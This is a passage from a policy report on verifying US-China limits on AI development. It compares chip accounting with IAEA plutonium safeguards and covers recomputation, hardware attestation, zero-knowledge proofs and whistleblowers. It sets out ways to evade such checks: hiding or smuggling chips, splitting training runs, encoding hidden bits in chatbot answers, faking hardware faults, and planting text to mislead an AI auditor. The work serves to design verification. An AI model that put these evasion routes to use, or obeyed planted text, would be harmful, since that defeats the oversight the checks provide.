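Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American developers also test models before releasing them, so the same uncertainty applies to them. A public model shows that its developer had reached at least that level by the release date, but it does not show how far the developer has gone since.

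A state's computing capacity puts a rough upper limit on its AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer with only Horinger would need methods about 14 times as efficient to match a run of the same length on all of Colossus 2. If methods become 6 times as efficient each year, the developer would need to be about a year and a half ahead. Such a lead would be hard to keep secret while researchers publish and change jobs. But this limit is only as reliable as the estimate of efficiency gains. At 2× a year the developer would need to be nearly four years ahead, and at 50× only about eight months. China also has other data centres, so a developer there may not be limited to Horinger's capacity.

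An agreement could make hidden models more common. Companies now publicise their best models because good scores attract customers and investors. Under a ceiling on capability, a company or ministry with a forbidden model would keep it private. The openness that makes AI observable today is voluntary, and neither government has promised to preserve it. START I legally required readable telemetry, and an AI agreement would need an equivalent, such as a right for each state to test the other's best models before release. METR's arrangement with OpenAI is a modest precedent, although METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. A right to test would still cover only the models that a state disclosed.

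Intelligence agencies would have to look for the rest, and it is hard to say how well they can. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the American intelligence community judged that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. Public evidence could largely support both judgments. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese open models is hard to track, even though anyone can download the models. Its report has a classified annex, so the public record may understate what the government knows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes national intelligence among six ways to verify an agreement but describes its effectiveness as unclear.

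Better information might not reassure governments. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Some suspected China had an advantage the benchmarks did not capture. A government that thinks this way will find it hard to accept any limit that depends on measuring its rival, because testing known models cannot rule out a better one the government has not seen.

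## Whether chips and data centres can be counted like fissile material

A government can't test a model that its rival keeps secret, but it may be able to count the chips that could have trained it. People who propose this often point to the IAEA's system of accounting for civilian uranium and plutonium. Chips in a declared building should be easier to count than plutonium, but it is much harder to be sure that a country has declared all its chips.

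### How inspectors account for plutonium

The IAEA checks a nuclear plant in much the way that an auditor checks a company's books. The plant's operator measures all the nuclear material on site, records what arrives and leaves over the following period (usually a year), and then measures everything again. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements to make sure that the operator hasn't falsified them. The IAEA calls the gap between the books and the final measurement "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

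MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and then measures 560 kg. According to its records, it should have 600 kg, so 40 kg is unaccounted for.

If a site holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure should be investigated. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the accounts rarely balance exactly, because every measurement has some error and material clings to the equipment.

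The IAEA judges a gap against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating these figures as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded already, which makes any change a political question.

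The method works badly at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 percent in such a plant's material balance. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors therefore can't raise an alarm over every gap. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, they can keep false alarms to 5 percent by ignoring any shortfall below 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. To be detected 95 percent of the time, a theft must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 80 kg, the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg. A state that took only 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if it took nothing.

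Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a similar calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to handle slightly less plutonium. Miller found that with one physical inventory a year, inspectors could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the IAEA responded to such limits by lowering its goal to what its instruments could achieve. More frequent inventories would help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them, but a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week.

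A plant at Tokai in Japan, which made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium, shows how long a discrepancy in the accounts can last. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator believed that it had stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material. The instrument that measured plutonium in the gloveboxes had an error of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the gloveboxes cut open, and the operator resisted until an American pressure group publicised the dispute. Cleaning out and replacing the gloveboxes cost $100 million, and the operator did not announce that the discrepancy had fallen below 10 kg until November 1996.

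At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed the loss eight months after the leak began, which was still before the safety staff did, because several safety instruments were faulty. Nobody had stolen anything. An accounting gap shows that material is not where the records place it, but inspectors still have to find out why. Kuperman and colleagues note that inspectors who announce a possible theft may well be wrong, while those who wait for an explanation may miss the chance to give warning. Too many false alarms can also lead operators to ignore the detectors or switch them off.

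### A balance sheet for chips

Accelerators can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies, so at a declared data centre the number inspectors find should match the number on the books. If the books list 20,000 chips and inspectors find 19,990, they know exactly how many are missing and, from the serial numbers, which ones. Chips can't dissolve or stick to pipes as material in a reprocessing plant can, and counting them involves no equivalent of the 1 percent measurement error at those plants. Seals and cameras should also work better on rows of server racks than in a reprocessing plant, where Kuperman and colleagues note that pipes, valves and tanks get in the way.

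States could still cheat on the count. The IAEA lists tricks it must guard against, including borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. The owner of a data centre could likewise borrow chips for a day, or fill server cases with cheaper ones. Inspectors could respond by visiting several sites at once and verifying each chip's identity with a secret key built into it. An owner could also report working chips as broken and sell them. To prevent this, the agreement could require owners to hand over broken chips or destroy them in front of inspectors.

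The same equation works for a whole country, with the chips it makes or imports as additions and those it exports or scraps as removals. Counting is easier because the industry is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that one company, TSMC, makes approximately 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Its records could show how many it had made and who had bought them. The IAEA already compares what one state says it shipped with what another says it received, and inspectors could do the same with chips.

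Chips could also report their location, one of the methods Wasil and colleagues list. For example, a computer at a known place could send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with its key and return. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 km away. A chip that doesn't reply may be hidden, broken or switched off. Chip makers would have to build in such features, which have little record of working against a determined state.

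Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a "hardware inventory report", modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants submit. The operator of a data centre would confidentially list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such a report. Two states could exchange these lists without such a body, as the United States and Russia did with databases of their missiles. Secrecy might be a greater difficulty. In 2004 Brazil kept large parts of its enrichment plant at Resende behind walls and coverings to protect its technology from IAEA inspectors, and AI companies may be just as protective of how they connect and cool their chips.

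### What one percent would be worth

The larger errors would come from the opening balance, the number of chips a country holds when the agreement begins. Neither the United States nor China has had to declare its stock, so any national total is an outsider's estimate. The table below uses round numbers instead. For scale, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had 200,000 chips in 2025, so a stock of five million would fill 25 sites of that size. The table assumes the same chip as the earlier examples, sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

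| Chips in the country | 1 percent missing | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days |

With a stock of 20 million chips, a count that was 99 percent complete would miss 200,000, enough for another Colossus. This is the worst case, because it assumes that the violator has gathered all the missing chips into working clusters. Most of them might be in warehouses, university laboratories or scrapyards, much as most of the missing plutonium at Tokai was in the gloveboxes, but inspectors couldn't assume that.

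Negotiators would also have to decide how many missing chips matter. If training methods became six times as efficient each year, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a model that took 10,000 chips one year would take about 1,700 chips for a run of the same length the next year, and 280 the year after. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for uranium since 1980, but negotiators would need to revise a significant quantity of chips almost every year. Each time, inspectors would need a more complete count of a stock that might be growing.

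Resale and smuggling make a complete count of chips difficult. A chip's manufacturer may know its serial number and first buyer, but the chip may have changed hands since. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries, so companies that evaded those rules have a reason not to declare their chips. An accurate initial count of China's chips would probably require an amnesty, and Washington would have to accept that some of its export controls had failed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that smugglers could divert or tamper with chips before they reach a secure site.

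China also makes its own AI chips, and inspectors can't check its figures for those against a foreign supplier's records. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade customs checks. They propose inspecting chip factories, which would give inspectors a count at the source but would let them into some of the most secretive plants in either country. A violator could also get around the checks by using older chips. If an older chip did a quarter as much arithmetic for the same power, a violator would need 40,000 of them to replace 10,000 modern ones and would use four times the electricity, which would make the site easier to find.

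### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Even perfect accounting at declared sites can't detect undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore requires states to account for the use of known AI data centres and to rule out hidden ones, including large numbers of chips spread across many places.

Electricity use is an obvious clue to a hidden data centre. Colossus needed about 300 MW for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW a chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 10,000 chips draw about 15 MW. A single electric furnace at a steelworks can draw several times as much, and a large aluminium smelter draws hundreds of megawatts. A violator could therefore pass off 10,000 chips as an ordinary factory with a plausible reason to run day and night, but would need something like a smelter as cover for 200,000.

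Wasil and colleagues think analysts could estimate a site's number of operations from its energy use. At 1.5 kW a chip, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips would use about 10 GWh. They caution that such estimates may detect only large violations. A violator could also put the data centre inside a power plant, so its electricity never crossed the public grid.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which an infrared camera can detect from above. Commercial satellite images can also show objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units. But Wasil and colleagues point out that the operator could bury the building and pump its heat into a large body of water. It would not have to be especially large, since a river flowing at 3.6 cubic metres a second could carry away 15 MW and warm by only 1 °C.

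Customs records might also show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres need, and banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of American military equipment before approving a licence and again after delivery. Buyers can hide behind shell companies, so such checks work best when the seller's government is willing to track the goods after the sale.

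A violator could also split a training run between sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would draw only 1.5 MW apiece, which is hard to notice from outside. But the sites would have to keep their copies of the model in step, which is difficult. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, a full update is 2 terabytes and takes about 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Exchanging one after every training step could leave the chips idle for much of the run. Developers can instead let each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, though this usually makes training less efficient.

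Splitting a run also creates more sites to discover, each with its own staff, deliveries and connections. If a rival had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each of the ten sites, it would have about a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one. Splitting would help the violator avoid detection only if a single large site had a greater than 65 percent chance of being noticed.

By the same arithmetic, five independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site would together find it 83 percent of the time, which is the reason for using several at once. In practice the methods would often fail together, because a buried data centre beside a power plant in a closed military area would go undetected by imagery, infrared cameras and grid data. These percentages are illustrative, and the real chances could be much higher or lower.

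*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. For hidden sites, it gives more weight to whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs engineers, and a violator has to keep all of them quiet. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, since a government could otherwise stop its employees from contacting an inspectorate. But the engineers at a secret site may not be on any list of people to interview, and a small, loyal team may never talk.

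### Where the comparison breaks down

Uranium's enrichment level gives some indication of its intended use. Fuel for nuclear power plants typically contains about 4 percent uranium-235. If inspectors find uranium enriched above 20 percent at a plant declared to make such fuel, they have good reason to suspect a weapons programme. Chips have no comparable property, because companies in many industries use the same accelerators for ordinary work.

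Chips also age faster than fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a bomb's worth that disappeared in 1990 is still dangerous. A hidden chip wears out, and newer ones may outclass it within a few years. If chips kept improving, errors in the initial inventory would gradually matter less. An agreement that froze chip production would lose this benefit. Better training methods would also make the hidden chips more useful for as long as they lasted.

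Model weights are the greatest problem for the comparison with fissile material. Material accounting works because plutonium that leaves one place must be somewhere else. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so every inventory still balances after a theft. The weights of the trillion-number model above would fit on a portable drive, or could be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. Inspectors who find missing plutonium can weigh it and lock it up again, but nobody can prove that every copy of a stolen file has been deleted.

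Counting chips would still be useful after a model had leaked, because every running copy needs hardware, so a state with few chips could run few copies at once. But inspectors would learn more from a chip count about how widely a state could use a forbidden model than about whether it has one.

### Evaluating the whole country

The IAEA no longer relies only on accounts from individual plants. After missing secret work in Iraq and elsewhere, it began in the 1990s to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Its analysts now work out the plausible paths by which a state could acquire one significant quantity. For example, a state might divert used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The IAEA then plans its checks to detect activity along each path.

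Krawec examines 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses in these evaluations. They draw on what the state reports, what inspectors find, and other material such as news, trade data and information from third countries. She credits the system's success to analysts checking these sources against one another. Her most feasible proposal for AI is a public version of the IAEA's open-source database, which automatically collects articles, company announcements and social media posts for analysts to review. Independent researchers could start one without any government's consent.

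This is a better model for AI than plant accounting, because no single kind of evidence is likely to expose a secret training run. Analysts could compare a country's declared chips with its imports, its factories' output and its use of electricity, and ask why some of its researchers had stopped publishing. Mapping the paths to a forbidden model would also make them consider the theft of weights, which a chip count does not cover.

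However, the IAEA's experience also shows the danger of relying too much on such evaluations. When it finds no sign of undeclared activity in a state, it can reduce some inspections at declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues argue that this is safe only if the IAEA can find every hidden plant and the state can't process its material in a second country, and they doubt both assumptions. Lyman notes that even the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that its extra powers would not guarantee finding all undeclared activities. Using a second country would be easier with AI, since a developer can rent computing power abroad without moving any chips. An AI inspectorate would do better to add evaluations of the whole country to its chip counts than to replace one with the other.

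The IAEA has also never applied its full system to the United States or China, the states that matter most here. Its overall verdict covers states that have put all their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards and accepted the Additional Protocol. Even these states may take material out of safeguards for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have voluntary agreements instead. Each offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses some to inspect. Inspectors try to detect whether material has been improperly withdrawn from the chosen facilities, but they do not look for undeclared nuclear plants. An AI agreement would require both countries to accept a search for undeclared data centres.

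## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even if both countries declared all their data centres and let inspectors count every chip, the inspectors would not know whether the chips were running models for customers or training a forbidden one. The owner could show them by handing over the code, data and model weights, but that would reveal trade secrets, customers' conversations and the model itself.

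Several proposals therefore rely on recomputation. The owner keeps records of what the chips did, inspectors choose a few records at random, and a trusted computer repeats the recorded work to check that the results match. The inspectors would learn whether the records were true without reading them, much as the soft cover at missile bases let arms inspectors count re-entry vehicles without seeing their design.

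### One check from start to finish

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such check from start to finish. Nobody has yet built the system. The paper assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all its companies and has the world's most advanced hackers.

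Suppose the owner of a data centre declares that its chips run a chatbot on a permitted model. A customer's question arrives over a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A device called a network tap copies this traffic, cuts the copy into pieces and computes a hash of each piece. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.

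The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the traffic records. The owner can't rewrite the records after that, because they would no longer match the inspectors' hashes. Cryptographers call this committing to the records. The owner also computes each hash independently, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else, and writes a manifest listing which piece of work each group of hashes belongs to.

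At any later date, the inspectors can pick some hashes at random. The owner then feeds the records behind those hashes, the model and the settings needed to repeat the calculation into a group of computers inside the data centre, which is sealed so that only its verdict gets out. These computers hash the records again and compare the results with the hashes the inspectors picked. They then run the declared model on the customer's question and compare the new answer with the recorded one. If the answers match, the computers check that the work was permitted, for example that the model is on an agreed list.

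The check can also end early. If the owner can't produce a record that matches the hash, the owner fails. If the recomputation gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from one another, no verdict leaves the room and somebody has to investigate.

An exact match is hard to get because accelerators round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, which can occasionally change a word in the answer. Cankaya proposes that the owner log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Another machine could then repeat the same arithmetic in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with an emulator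 that is still slow.

Training is harder to check than running a chatbot. The checking computers can start from one saved copy of the weights and repeat the updates on the declared data, which should produce the next saved copy. But chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors could put a tap around a group of only a few hundred chips running a chatbot, while for training they might have to put it around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside.

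### How many checks are enough

If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records were false and the inspectors checked 300, they would catch the owner about 95 percent of the time, because the probability of missing every false record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

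| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records. Three hundred checks across a hundred buildings give the same assurance as three hundred in one, which makes the method practical.

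A serious violation would probably take up a noticeable share of the records. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips needed 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the owner of a data centre with 200,000 chips disguised that run as chatbot traffic, they would have to falsify 5 percent of the month's records, assuming each record covers the same amount of computing. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching it with 59 checks. If the owner spread the same work over a year, the share would fall to 0.4 percent, and inspectors would need about 750 checks for the same chance of catching it. If the work were spread over a year and five million chips, they would need about 19,000 checks, still very few compared with the number of requests that so many chips answer.

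These figures depend on dividing the work into small pieces. If the owner saved the weights of a 29-day training run once an hour, there would be about 700 hour-long segments, and checking 300 of them would mean repeating more than 40 percent of the run. Repeating single training steps would take less computation, but inspectors would need the weights from just before each chosen step, and each saved copy of a trillion-parameter model takes at least 2 terabytes.

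The formula also assumes that a check on a false record always exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the false records examined, 300 checks would detect a 1 percent violation 78 percent of the time rather than 95 percent.

Honest records have to pass almost every time too. If hardware faults made one honest check in a thousand fail, a round of 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, while a cheater could try to pass off a real violation as a fault. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on increasingly intrusive steps for investigating the rest, but it does not say what those steps should be.

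The most important assumption is that the records cover all the chips. Even if every record is truthful, inspectors cannot find an unrecorded training run by randomly sampling the records, whether the run took place at an undeclared site or on declared chips that were supposedly idle.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a partial remedy called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what every chip did, inspectors verify it, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The unexplained share has to be small, because even 2 percent of the chip-hours in a data centre with 200,000 chips equals 4,000 chips working full time, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 72 days. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so inspectors need to know how fast each declared job should have run to tell how much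 capacity was left over.

### Who owns the checking computer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but describes this as "a tall order". The owner fears that the checking computer will be used to steal the model, and the inspectors fear that it will approve false records.

Opening the chips for inspection would not prove that they can be trusted. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip during manufacture by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely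 simple chips.

Cankaya proposes putting at least three small clusters in the data centre, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, with parts from different suppliers. All three receive the same records, and a verdict is released only if they agree.

Optical splitters let the owner see everything the inspectors' computer sends out. A splitter is little more than strands of glass fibre fused together, so both sides can examine it under a microscope. The owner's equipment also converts each outgoing signal from light to electricity and back, and changes its timing, to remove any message the inspectors' computer may have hidden in the signal's shape or timing. The inspectors get a copy of the converted signal so they can check that the owner hasn't changed the verdict.

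If either side still distrusts the powerful accelerators in its own cluster, it could pair them with a much simpler computer that it trusts. The simple computer would send an accelerator only the question, then compare the accelerator's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged accelerator couldn't fake a match, because it wouldn't have the recorded answer.

This is an ingenious way to avoid the need for shared hardware, but the owner would have to let a rival's computer read the owner's model weights inside the owner's building. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits of leakage could matter. The inspectors' computer could also signal one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

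Restricting an auditor to a few possible answers helps limit leakage. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most 2 bits, so a thousand answers carry at most 250 bytes. This is far too little to copy a model, but a rival that chose its questions well could still learn something valuable, such as whether the developer had adopted a particular training method. The owner could also plant text in the files to mislead the auditor. Agentic Witnessing relies on security features built into chips, so two rival states would have to add their own protections.

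### Work that never enters the records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. Recomputation depends on these layers for evidence that no other work took place.

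In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic. Using random numbers that both sides help to generate, it also overwrites parts of each data packet where the owner could hide a message. It then sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information.

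The gateway would not stop a forbidden training run inside the building. It is meant to stop the owner from getting the results out, and its designers estimate how much could still get past:

- Hidden messages in the chatbot's answers are the largest gap. If recomputation tolerates small rounding differences, a dishonest owner could encode about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). At 2,000 tokens per second on each of 200,000 chips, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.
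- Faked hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day, because the owner can choose the point at which an answer breaks off.

The first figure is a worst case, in which every chip runs at full capacity and the owner controls every answer. Exact recomputation would largely close this gap, and Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for reproducible calculations with supposedly little loss of speed. The second figure is small, but 1,000 bits is about two lines of text, which would be enough to report the conclusion of a secret research project, though not to export the model that carried it out.

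Nobody has yet tested the gateway as hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Existing network equipment already performs similar tasks at the higher speed, so speed may not be the main difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They have yet to show that the gateway would withstand attack by a state. The design also depends on guards and sensors being able to rule out other ways of communicating, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power lines.

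Power meters can help detect unrecorded work, because every operation uses energy, but their readings alone put only a weak limit on how much work could be hidden. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found this in tests on Nvidia's A100 chips, reported in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy that an operation needs depends on choices the owner controls, such as the number format. An owner could do the declared work using less energy and spend the energy saved on secret work, and the total would still match what inspectors would expect. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work exceeding the chips' entire capacity for declared work. Inspectors could set a much tighter limit if they also repeated the declared work under known conditions, so power meters seem more useful alongside recomputation than as a replacement for it.

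Inspectors could also fill the chips' memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Full memory has no room for a secret model. The chips could fetch the answers from another machine, but that would take one or two microseconds rather than about a tenth of one. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the drives would take hours, so the owner would lose some working time. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

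### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation would avoid much of this equipment. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about what it has run, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a more ambitious proposal, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. A secure processor would watch the information entering and leaving each chip and block any computation that broke the rules, such as a training run above the compute threshold. It would do this locally, without reporting the chip's work to anyone.

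Companies already use simpler versions. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it has piloted "double-blind" tests of its Gemini models, in which the outside evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the test questions. A hardware-backed system signs evidence that both remain private. The tests ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluator had to trust that Google had not tampered with the system. An evaluator working with Google may reasonably trust it, but the Chinese government would have much less reason to.

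The doubts about hardware are strongest here, because the method depends on one chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that concluded no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. If a state found a flaw built into the silicon, nobody could patch the chips already in use. A state that owns thousands of the same chips can practise breaking them in private for years and attack the monitored ones only when it is confident of success.

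*Verifying International Agreements on AI* still considers security features inside the chips promising, since they could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But insecure chips may need replacing, which would take years and cost far more than adding taps to existing ones. A processor that can block computations could also let a rival switch off a country's data centres. To prevent this, the flexHEG proposal calls for publishing the whole design and requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules.

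### Proofs without a trusted computer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can convince inspectors that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The owner commits to a model, runs it, and produces a mathematical proof that the model gave a particular answer to a particular question. The inspectors check the proof on their own computer, and no foreign machine reads the weights.

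*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts such proofs into three classes. The first covers a model's answers. The second covers training and shows that each update used the declared data and weights. The third shows only that the training had a chosen property, for instance that the finished model reaches a claimed score on examples picked by an auditor. This third kind of proof takes no more computation for a long run than for a short one, but it would not reveal how much compute the run had used, which is what a compute threshold limits.

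The main obstacle to proving an entire calculation is the time it takes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts this at hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters. It proposes a faster method, in which the owner commits to all the intermediate steps of a calculation but reveals only a few randomly chosen ones, which gives a weaker, statistical guarantee.

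Random sampling could make even the proofs that need the most computation practical. Cankaya starts from zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. If the owner of 200,000 chips set aside 100 of them, those could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and a day without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or half a percent of the total. This estimate assumes that the computation needed for a proof keeps rising as slowly as it did among much smaller models.

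Another limitation of these proofs is that they work with whole numbers, while AI chips round decimals, so the proven calculation may differ slightly from the one that ran. Most also require the owner to publish the model's architecture. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference with little computation, which might let an owner report computing that never took place and use the chips for something else. No proof about a recorded job can rule out that the chips also ran an unrecorded one.

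### People who would know

Staff who had falsified the records or bypassed the taps would know it and could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes the most ready of its six layers, because they are simple, have precedents and need no new technology. Interviews might expose inconsistencies between employees' accounts, but some people lie well, and governments could abuse better lie detectors for other purposes. A third country may be unable to check what national intelligence agencies claim to have found.

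What staff say and what technical checks find could reinforce each other. A failed recomputation would give inspectors a date and a group of chips to ask staff about, and a whistleblower could tell inspectors which records to recompute. But a government could punish the families of those who talked, so interviews would be least reliable in the closed states that worry other governments most.

### How soon it could work

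The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would require major investment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious and gives no date. It predicts that methods that rely on people would provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably evade technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress.

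Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. These are design targets, and the installation time doesn't include finishing the design or having experts test it by attacking it. Researchers still don't know how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre in practice, and nobody has built the gateway's packet-cleaning device in the fixed, unprogrammable form that a treaty would probably need.

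Interest has grown quickly. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which covered recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and analogue sensors. In July, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo has a commercial interest, as it is developing some of the verification hardware.

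Chinese writers have taken up the idea too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of small calculations, but the computation zkLLM requires suggests that such proofs are not yet practical for everything a frontier model does.

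*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western authors, proposes turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing, with officials and companies involved. It also discusses how the two countries could develop the technology in a way that both trust.

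How soon any of this is usable may depend on whether the United States and China develop it together. A tap tested only in one country's laboratories would do little to reassure the other. The United States and the Soviet Union took more than a year to agree on the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which was a much simpler device.

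## Whether a violator can be identified

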